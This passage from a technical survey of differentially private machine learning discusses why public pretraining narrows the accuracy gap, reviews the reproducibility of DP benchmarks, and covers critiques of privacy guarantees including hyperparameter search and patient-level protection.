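Their evidence comes from fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a compressed RoBERTa, on SST-2 at $\varepsilon=8$. They trained about 7 million weights in the attention layers and reached roughly 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without DP. They saved the average clipped gradients from 2,000 updates, before noise was added, and found the directions in which these varied most. When they retrained the model using only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million weights, it did as well as before.

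The retraining result is good evidence that the useful signal occupies few directions, but weaker evidence for the exact condition in the theorem. The gradients' strength along the $k$-th direction (the singular value) fell roughly as $k^{-0.6}$. That rate would be just fast enough if it applied to $G_k$, but $G_k$ measures everything outside the top $k$ directions together, and the sum of so many slowly shrinking parts falls much more slowly than any one of them. Li and colleagues say they have not fully validated the condition, and they tested one model on one task.

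If the result holds more widely, it would explain why Li, Tramèr and colleagues got about the same accuracy from training every weight of RoBERTa-Base as from LoRA. Noise in the extra directions would do little harm, so removing those directions would not help much.

### Flat directions

A gradient shows which way the loss slopes, but the damage from noise also depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from a good path. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, calculated how much one step of DP-SGD lowers the loss for each example it processes. With the best possible learning rate, the improvement is approximately

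$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\lVert G\rVert^4}{B\,G^{\top}HG+\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)+\dfrac{\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)}{Bc^2}} .$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient, $H$ the matrix of curvatures, $\Sigma$ the variation between examples' gradients, and $c$ the average factor by which clipping shortens them. Setting $\sigma=0$ and $c=1$ gives the formula for standard training. DP therefore slows learning through the term containing $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, the total curvature over all directions.

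Sha and colleagues' formula for choosing layers assumed the same maximum curvature in every direction, so its estimate of the damage from noise grew with the number of trained weights. Total curvature need not grow with that number. If 100 of a million directions had a curvature of 1 and the rest had a curvature of one millionth, the total would be about 101, and noise would do roughly a ten-thousandth of the damage it would do if every direction had a curvature of 1.

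The formula also explains why batches can be too large. A larger $B$ shrinks the noise term but increases $B\,G^{\top}HG$, the cost of using more examples than a step needs. For a given noise multiplier, the best size is

$$B^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)}{c^2\,G^{\top}HG}} .$$

At this size, DP-SGD makes as much progress per example as standard SGD with a batch twice as large. If $B^*$ is small, doubling the batch hardly reduces progress per example.

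Bu and colleagues measured these terms while training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. When they trained the model from scratch, total curvature rose within five passes over the data and stayed high until about the fortieth. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained version, the curvature fell quickly, and a batch of about 100 was enough for fast progress. These results directly support the theory, though for only one network and dataset.

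They also fine-tuned several pre-trained versions of the same transformer design. In the next table, the weaker version learned from ImageNet without labels. The stronger one learned from ImageNet and then ImageNet-21K with labels, and processed about 14 times as many images in all. The gaps are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between standard fine-tuning and private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=8$.

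| Dataset | Gap, weaker pre-training | Gap, stronger pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Food101 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| SVHN | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The gap shrank on every dataset, but proportionally least on SVHN, whose images of house numbers look least like the pre-training photographs. Bu and colleagues did not measure the curvature of these models, so the cause could be flatter directions, better features or more labels.

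The analysis also assumes that clipping shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. In four experiments, clipping without noise hardly affected how fast the models learned. Yet the paper lists clipping, rather than noise, as the main cause of the loss that remains in fine-tuning. If so, the formula explains why noise does little harm but leaves much of the remaining gap unexplained.

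### Features that are almost perfect

A linear probe is trained only on the features that the frozen network produces. Late in a classifier's training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, and the points for different classes tend to be as far apart as possible. Researchers call this neural collapse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, asked what happens if a public model's features nearly fit this pattern on the private data.

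If two classes have ideal features $e_1$ and $-e_1$, the classifier only has to learn the one axis they lie on. DP adds noise along every axis, but an image with ideal features has no component along the others, so noise on those axes can't affect its predicted label.

Real features miss the ideal point by some vector $v$. Let $\beta$ be the largest deviation in any coordinate. With $p$ features, $v$ can be up to $\beta\sqrt p$ long, and noise now affects the prediction through it. Let $s=\beta^2p$ be the square of that greatest length. For one step of noisy gradient descent from zero weights, Wang and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most

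$$e^{-\rho n^2/(2(1+s)^2)}+e^{-n/(8s^2+8s/3)} .$$

$\rho$ measures the privacy level in a variant of DP, with $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\log(1/\delta)}$. If $\beta\le 1/\sqrt p$, then $s\le 1$ and the bound no longer depends on the number of features. With perfect features, about 21 examples would be enough for a 1% error rate at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

Measured features don't meet the condition. On CIFAR-10, the typical $\beta$ was about 0.1 for a vision transformer and 0.2 for a ResNet-50, both pre-trained on ImageNet. The transformer has 768 features, so its limit is 0.036. But the condition is stricter than necessary, because Wang and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length 1, so $v$ can't be longer than 2, while the theorem allows for a length of 2.8. Exceeding the limit also need not do much harm. With the transformer's $\beta$, the part of the bound that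 contains $\rho$ requires about 180 examples instead of 21, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, though it also has ten classes rather than two.

In a more direct test, they varied the number of features by dropping some or adding copies. At $\varepsilon=2$, this barely changed the private probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise to the test images' features, the private probe got much worse as the number of features grew, but this growth generally didn't affect the standard probe. Reducing the features to their ten main directions restored the private probe's accuracy. However, they computed those directions from the private features without DP, so a developer would need to compute them from public data or use some of the privacy budget.

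### How public data could choose the basin

These theories describe training that begins from a good starting point. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, tried to explain why private training has trouble reaching one. They began with a contrast in Li, Tramèr and colleagues' results on restaurant descriptions. Pre-training raised GPT-2's BLEU score by 3.7 points without DP, from 65.7 to 69.5, but by 38.9 points at $\varepsilon=8$. If pre-training only supplied useful knowledge, one would expect the two gains to be more similar.

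They hypothesize that training has two phases. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, or basins, and training must first reach a good basin and then find its bottom. Early gradients may point only weakly towards the right basin, so noise can easily send the model into a worse one. Inside the basin, the problem is close to convex, and training on private data can solve it.

Ganesh and colleagues prove that such problems exist by building one from the task of estimating an average. With $d$ coordinates and $n$ records, the lowest achievable error is of the order of

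$$\frac1n\ \text{ without DP}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2}\ \text{ with DP.}$$

Suppose finding the basin means estimating 100 million coordinates, and there are 100 public and 10,000 private records. At $\varepsilon=1$, the private records give an error of about 1, which is too large to be useful, while the public records give 0.01. Inside the basin there are only 100 coordinates to estimate, but errors count 100 times as much, so the public records give an error of about 1 and the private records about 0.01. Training on the public records and then on the private ones solves the problem, though neither dataset is enough alone.

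A second version of the theorem allows unlimited public data from a different source, as long as it still points to the right basin. Public data isn't essential in either version, since by the same formula about 100,000 private records could solve the example without any public ones. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that a little public data can replace a lot of private data.

To test the hypothesis on real data, they treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and the other 58,000 as private. They tried different ways of dividing 200 passes over the public images between before and after private training, and doing them all before worked best. In another test, they trained privately throughout but reduced the noise for one pass over the data. At $\varepsilon=8$, accuracy was 54.0% when the reduced-noise pass came first and 52.0% when it came last. At $\varepsilon=1$, the difference was within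 the error range.

In convex problems, reducing noise late in training helps more than reducing it early, so the result fits the idea that early training is a different kind of problem. It also suggests that if a pre-trained model is already in a good basin, private fine-tuning should benefit more from reducing noise late than early, which these experiments don't test.

Finally, they compared three speech recognition models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English. They trained the first on all the data without DP. They trained the second without DP on 10% of the data and then privately on the rest, and it ended in the same basin as the first. The third, trained only privately, ended about 2.6 times as far from the first as the second did, beyond a ridge of higher loss. They mapped the loss only on a flat slice through three points, using 128 samples, so a path around the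 ridge could exist outside the slice.

### Why some gap remains

None of these results removes the cost of privacy at a finite $\varepsilon$. Suppose two datasets differ in one record and have different best models. A standard algorithm can always return the right one. A private algorithm that usually returns the first dataset's best model must sometimes return the same model for the second. From the definition of DP, the chance of a wrong choice on at least one of the two datasets is no lower than

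$$\frac{1-\delta}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

This is about 27% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.03% at $\varepsilon=8$. It is always above zero, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a real model loses, because two models whose training data differ by one record are usually about equally good.

In the averaging problem, ignoring constants, privacy adds $d/(\varepsilon^2n)$ times the sampling error. This extra error shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. With $d$ = 3 million coordinates and $n$ = 1.28 million records, as in the ImageNet linear probe, it is 4% of the sampling error at $\varepsilon=8$ and 230% at $\varepsilon=1$.

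These statements concern difficult datasets or averages over many runs. A private model can still match a standard one on a particular test, such as CIFAR-10, where both scored 98.9%.

### Calibration and fairness

The same theories give no reason to expect that a private model will be well calibrated. Wang and colleagues bound the share of wrong labels, which doesn't depend on confidence. They show that with perfect features, any learning rate works equally well. But a learning rate ten times as large makes the weights ten times as large, which in a two-class model can raise a confidence of 73% to above 99.99% without changing any labels.

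Loss depends on confidence, so a bound on loss limits miscalibration to some extent. But Li and colleagues assume gradients short enough to need no clipping, and Bu and colleagues assume that clipping doesn't change the average direction. Both analyses therefore leave out the harm that seems to come from clipping, which Zhang and colleagues' calibration experiments point to as the main cause of overconfidence.

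Every bound here concerns an average over all the data, so none guarantees fairness to small groups. A direction that matters only to a small group adds little to the average gradient, so the 100 directions that preserved DistilRoBERTa's overall accuracy might leave out what the model needs for that group. Li and colleagues did not test this. The impossibility results on fairness don't show whether this happens either, since they concern exact criteria or worst cases.

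Wang and colleagues come closest to the question with an experiment on unequal class sizes. They created 10,000 artificial examples with perfectly collapsed features in ten classes and trained a private classifier on them at $\varepsilon=1$. Making some classes rarer did not reduce the classifier's accuracy unless they also shifted the features by a constant offset of up to 0.1 per coordinate.

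## Reproductions and criticism of the benchmarks

Few studies have tested whether other researchers can reproduce published findings that private models match standard ones, or whether those findings hold on data that people want to protect. Both must be true for the findings to be useful to a hospital or a company.

### Eleven methods run again

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) re-ran eleven methods for training private image classifiers. Papers from 2020 to 2024 had presented each one as the best of its time. All eleven gave results consistent with the published ones under the original conditions, but only seven still delivered the full improvement when the dataset, the network or the privacy level changed.

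One of the four failures was Cattan and colleagues' method of training only the first and last layers. They had tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one type of network and reported single runs. With a vision transformer on six datasets, it did no better than training the last layer alone. Another was ScaleNorm, an extra normalisation layer, which raised a basic network's accuracy by about a percentage point but lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 73.0% once the network's other layers were in a better order.

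The other two failures concern clipping. Automatic clipping, which spares the developer from choosing a clipping norm, was only as accurate as ordinary clipping. Mixed ghost clipping saves memory, but earlier tests used only pre-trained transformers, so its good results might have been due to the transformers. On one of these networks at $\varepsilon=1$, it reached 95.1%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary clipping. Both methods should produce the same clipped gradients, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in code or settings than to the method itself.

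The count of seven successes is a little generous. One of the seven methods trains the normalisation layers and 1% of the other weights. On its original three datasets it beat training the whole network, but on three new ones it did worse than a linear probe. Bao helped invent another of the methods, so the verdict on that one isn't independent.

Some of the successes depend on the privacy level. De and colleagues' augmented copies raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 77.8% at $\varepsilon=8$, but only from 32.2% to 32.4% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Tramèr and Boneh's scattering features were four points more accurate than De and colleagues' method at $\varepsilon=1$, but six points less accurate at $\varepsilon=8$.

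Most of these tests compare one private method with another. A method can pass them all even if the private model performs far worse than a standard one.

### Chance and the size of the gap

Bao and Bindschaedler also measured the gap between private and standard training directly. They trained each model 500 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The table shows accuracy in percent. The fine-tuned model is a vision transformer.

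| Training | Privacy | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 77.6 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| From scratch | $\varepsilon=8$ | 66.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 98.32 | 98.17 | 98.33 |
| Fine-tuned | $\varepsilon=8$ | 98.01 | 97.86 | 98.14 |
| Fine-tuned | $\varepsilon=1$ | 97.83 | 97.45 | 98.06 |

Accuracy varies much less between runs for fine-tuned models than for models trained from scratch. Even the best of the 500 private runs at $\varepsilon=8$ scored below the worst standard run, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap. But the gap is only 0.3 points, or about 31 of the 10,000 test images.

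Most papers report three runs or fewer, which leaves room for lucky results. For small samples, Bao and Bindschaedler recommend a paired t-test. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between two methods over $n$ paired runs and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the test uses

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}.$$

A value far from zero is unlikely to arise by chance. To see how easily someone could cheat, they took ten runs of a single method, presented the best three as a new method and compared them with three random runs. If all the runs were chosen at random, a test at the 5% level would find a false improvement about 50 times in 1,000. With the best three runs at $\varepsilon=8$, the t-test found one 153 times, and the common check of whether the error bars overlap found one 357 times. The figures for standard training were nearly as high, at 141 and 345, so DP only slightly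 worsens an existing problem.

Picking a good seed also breaks the privacy guarantee, which requires noise that an attacker can't predict.

CIFAR-10 is an unusually favourable dataset. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned the same kind of transformer on several other datasets for five passes over the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, but the paper lists no $\varepsilon$ beside these scores.

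| Dataset | Private, all layers | Private, last layer | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 95.8 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 72.3 | 67.8 | 90.6 |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 30.6 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.5 | 67.9 | 84.5 |

On three of the four datasets, the better private model is 15 to 18 points behind. Some of that loss is avoidable, since in another experiment a network pre-trained on web images and captions reached 93.2% on Caltech 256 at $\varepsilon=8$ with augmented copies. Still, the CIFAR-10 result alone would have led a developer to expect almost no loss.

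### Test images that resemble the public ones

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that the usual benchmarks overestimate the value of public pre-training because the "private" images closely resemble the public ones. ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10, so a network pre-trained on it can already recognise a cat and mainly has to adapt to smaller pictures. Other experiments pre-train on JFT and treat ImageNet as private. Both datasets consist of images from the web, but researchers can download ImageNet and not JFT, so the "private" dataset is more accessible than the "public" one.

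Some models can do these tasks without any private training data, which amounts to $\varepsilon=0$. CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it. A similar model, BASIC, reaches 85.7% on ImageNet, only about three points below Berrada and colleagues' private model at $\varepsilon=8$. But on PCam, a medical dataset, BASIC reaches 59.6%, slightly better than guessing.

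The main question is whether public data represents sensitive tasks well enough for pre-training to help. Berrada and colleagues tried to answer it using chest X-rays, which look nothing like the everyday photographs in ImageNet-21K. Tramèr and colleagues accept the X-ray results as evidence that pre-training can carry over to specialised data. But they point out that Berrada and colleagues didn't train a private X-ray model from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much pre-training helped. They also note that a few pairs of datasets can't settle the general question.

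*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, 2025) supplies the missing comparison with different networks. An earlier benchmark, *DPMLBench* (Wei and colleagues, 2023), compared private training algorithms on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Benchmarks* instead proposes two medical datasets, CheXpert and EyePACS. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease.

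They also propose fixed conditions, so that a better score reflects a better method:

- $\varepsilon$ of 1, 3, 5 and 8, with $\delta$ set to the largest power of ten that is no greater than one over the number of training images;
- separate rankings for no public data, ImageNet, the web collection LAION-2B and unrestricted public data;
- a named privacy accountant;
- scores for models that see no private training data.

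CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would remain as tests of training from scratch. A public leaderboard tracks the results and marks them as unverified until someone reproduces them and checks the privacy proof.

The next table shows some of their own results, as AUC in percent. The Wide-ResNet is a convolutional network. Where indicated, it was pre-trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The large transformer was pre-trained on LAION-2B and kept frozen, and a small two-layer network was trained on its features.

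| Dataset | Model | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Scattering features, no public data | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, pre-trained | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert | Large transformer, frozen | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| EyePACS | Scattering features, no public data | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
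| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, pre-trained | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS | Large transformer, frozen | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

Pre-training on everyday images helped on both medical datasets, but much more on the retina photographs than on the X-rays. At $\varepsilon=8$ it raised the private Wide-ResNet's AUC by 23 points on the retina photographs and 3.9 points on the X-rays. At $\varepsilon=1$ the gain on the X-rays was 1.6 points, and scattering features, which use no public data, did almost as well there as the pre-trained Wide-ResNet. The benefit varied too much between the two datasets to predict it for a third.

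The recipe that De and colleagues developed on CIFAR-10 only partly carried over to CheXpert and EyePACS. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but generally not on EyePACS. EyePACS is the smaller dataset, and because the number of passes over the data was fixed, larger batches may have left too few training steps. Augmented copies usually helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.

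Mokhtari and colleagues found a gap of 5.0 points between the private and standard versions of a pre-trained Wide-ResNet on CheXpert at $\varepsilon=8$. Berrada and colleagues found a gap of 0.7 points at the same $\varepsilon$, and their private model, at 89.2%, beat every standard model in the table. They used a stronger network, better pre-training, larger batches and more passes over the data, whereas Mokhtari and colleagues searched only over the clipping norm and kept the other main settings fixed. The small gap on X-rays therefore took a lot of skilled work to achieve, and a team using a common network and default settings should expect a larger one.

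### Private information on the public web

Tramèr and colleagues object mainly to calling models fine-tuned with DP "private", because the fine-tuning does nothing to protect data memorised in pretraining. GPT-2, for example, had memorised the contact details of a real person, Peter W., from a web page. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Peter W. could still type the start of a sentence about his phone number and see the model complete it correctly.

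Web data also contains information that people did not publish themselves. GPT-2's training data included a log of a chat in which several people discussed sensitive political topics, probably without knowing they were being recorded. Tramèr and colleagues argue against blaming only whoever posted the log and not the model's developer, because a model can spread such information far beyond the obscure page it came from. They compare this to publishing someone's scattered personal details in one place. They also worry that leaks from models described as private could make people distrust DP even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

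Berrada and colleagues kept the fine-tuning guarantee meaningful by removing near duplicates from JFT-4B, so a private photograph can't leak through a copy in the unprotected data. This doesn't protect the other people in JFT-4B. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee excludes the pre-training data, but they don't consider this a major limitation because, they argue, non-sensitive public datasets are widely available. Tramèr and colleagues dispute that such datasets are widely available. Even ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity, and the creators of LAION-5B withdrew it after finding that it had indexed images of child sexual abuse.

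So the near-duplicate removal doesn't answer this objection. Pre-training on data whose owners have consented would answer it, and private pre-training would partly answer it. Bu and colleagues pursue private pre-training with a limited amount of public data. VaultGemma shows that private pre-training is possible for a language model with a billion weights, but with a substantial loss of ability.

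### Models too large for the user's own device

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that large models can shift the privacy risk from the people in the training data to the people who use the model. A large private model protects training records that a small standard model may leak, but it may run only on a provider's servers, while the small model can run on a phone. Users of the large model then have to send the provider their messages or scans, and DP doesn't limit what the provider sees.

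When they wrote this, language models for phones had about 25 million weights, and the best private language models were 100 to 10,000 times larger. They have since added that powerful small models now attract much more interest. Encryption that lets a server compute on data it can't read would solve the problem in principle, but they judged it several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

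Berrada and colleagues don't address this objection, but it applies less to their X-ray models. With 72 million weights, these take up about 0.3 gigabytes, so a hospital could run them on an ordinary computer. The objection applies more to their best ImageNet model, which has 947 million weights. It is strongest for language models, because the largest private models have often lost the least accuracy.

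### Whether epsilon = 8 is strong enough

Tramèr and colleagues call $\varepsilon=8$ "fairly weak" and $\varepsilon=1$ "much more reasonable". Berrada and colleagues reply that practitioners typically use values between 1 and 10. They concede that at $\varepsilon=8$ the basic inequality hardly restricts a membership inference attack, but argue that a real attacker usually has more than two candidates to choose from.

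Their audit on handwritten digits makes the difference more concrete. They added one image to the training set, a blank one they chose because it was easy to detect. The table shows the attacker's AUC for telling whether a model had trained on that image.

| Training images | AUC at $\varepsilon=1$ | AUC at $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

At $\varepsilon=8$, an unusual record in a small dataset was easy to detect. A typical record would be harder to detect, though a better attack could reveal more than this one did. Bao and Bindschaedler summarise work by Hu and colleagues, who found that models with the same $\varepsilon$ can leak very different amounts of information depending on their settings.

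How much performance drops under a stronger privacy guarantee depends on the task and the starting $\varepsilon$. For the pre-trained Wide-ResNet on EyePACS, going from $\varepsilon=8$ to $\varepsilon=3$ lowered the AUC by only 1.6 points, but going from 3 to 1 lowered it by another 9.9. Researchers who report only $\varepsilon=8$ may miss a chance to improve privacy with little loss in performance, and their readers can't tell at what $\varepsilon$ performance starts to fall steeply.

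### The privacy cost of choosing settings

A developer who trains ten models on the private data and publishes the best one has used each record ten times. If the developer published all ten and each had $\varepsilon=8$, simple addition would give a total of 80. The bell-curve calculation is less pessimistic. Ten runs with $\mu=1.57$ combine to

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=1.57\sqrt{10}\approx 5.0,$$

which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 33 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Publishing only the best model reveals less than this, and Papernot and Steinke have developed methods for bounding the leak. Few researchers use them when they report results.

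Berrada and colleagues chose learning rates by testing models on 10,000 images held out from each of the ImageNet and Places-365 training sets, but their stated $\varepsilon$ covers only a single training run. Bao and Bindschaedler's checklist includes accounting for hyperparameter search, and only three of the eleven papers they reviewed pass on this item. One of the three is by De and colleagues, and its reported $\varepsilon$ excludes the privacy loss from its search, so a paper can apparently pass without a full privacy calculation.

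The omission matters most when the results of private training are sensitive to its settings. A linear probe with standard settings may need little or no search. A developer can also choose settings using public or artificial data, which causes no privacy loss if the private records were not used to make that data.

### How well the standard model was tuned

In Mokhtari and colleagues' CheXpert results, the frozen transformer scores 82.27% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 82.28% without DP, but their standard Wide-ResNet scores 87.6%, so someone who didn't need DP would have no reason to use the frozen transformer. On EyePACS, the best standard model in their table reaches 83.6%, while a published result they list reaches 95.1%. The published result comes from a study of detecting the disease, so the task may not be exactly the same.

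Berrada and colleagues tuned their private models very carefully. They report that lowering the learning rate on a schedule significantly improves standard training but not private training, yet they used a constant learning rate for both their standard and private X-ray models. They also removed randomly altered images from training because these hurt the private models. If they also did this for the standard X-ray models, they removed a common remedy for overfitting, the problem that led them to stop standard training early on CheXpert.

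The gaps of 0.7 and 1.6 points on the X-rays are therefore probably smaller than the true gaps. The Places-365 comparison is sounder because its standard model slightly beat the best published result. That model scored 2.6 points higher than the private one. The calibration comparison lacks a standard model recalibrated in the same way as the private one.

### Protecting images or patients

Berrada and colleagues' guarantee of $\varepsilon=8$ applies only to what the model reveals about one image, but CheXpert contains 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, about 3.5 per patient. A patient is more likely to care whether the model reveals that any of their X-rays were in the data.

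The bell curves show how much this can matter. If an attacker accepts a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of patients with $k$ images that the attacker can detect is at most about

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+k\mu\right).$$

For the CheXpert run, the approximation for long runs of DP-SGD gives $\mu\approx1.54$. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this limits an attacker's detection rate to 22% for a patient with one image and 99% for a patient with three, so the patient with three images has almost no guaranteed protection. An attacker could approach the 99% limit only if all three images influenced the model in the same way, and real attacks usually fall well below both limits.

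Text raises the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for language models with private pre-training, a guarantee for each sentence doesn't protect a secret that appears in many sentences.

A developer can protect whole patients by combining the gradients of each patient's images before clipping. Berrada and colleagues had the patient identifiers this requires, because they used them to split CheXpert for their fairness audit. Grouping by patient reduces the dataset from about 224,000 records to 64,540. By the rough rule that $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $B\sqrt{T}/(\sigma N)$, keeping the same $\varepsilon$ with the same number of steps and records per batch would require a noise multiplier about 3.5 times as large, although averaging several images would make each patient's gradient less erratic. Nobody appears to have published the X-ray comparison with this kind of guarantee.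 The nearest evidence is Tobaben and colleagues' experiment with photographs from about 50,000 users. When they protected each user's whole collection at $\varepsilon=2$, the private model scored almost 16 points below the standard one.
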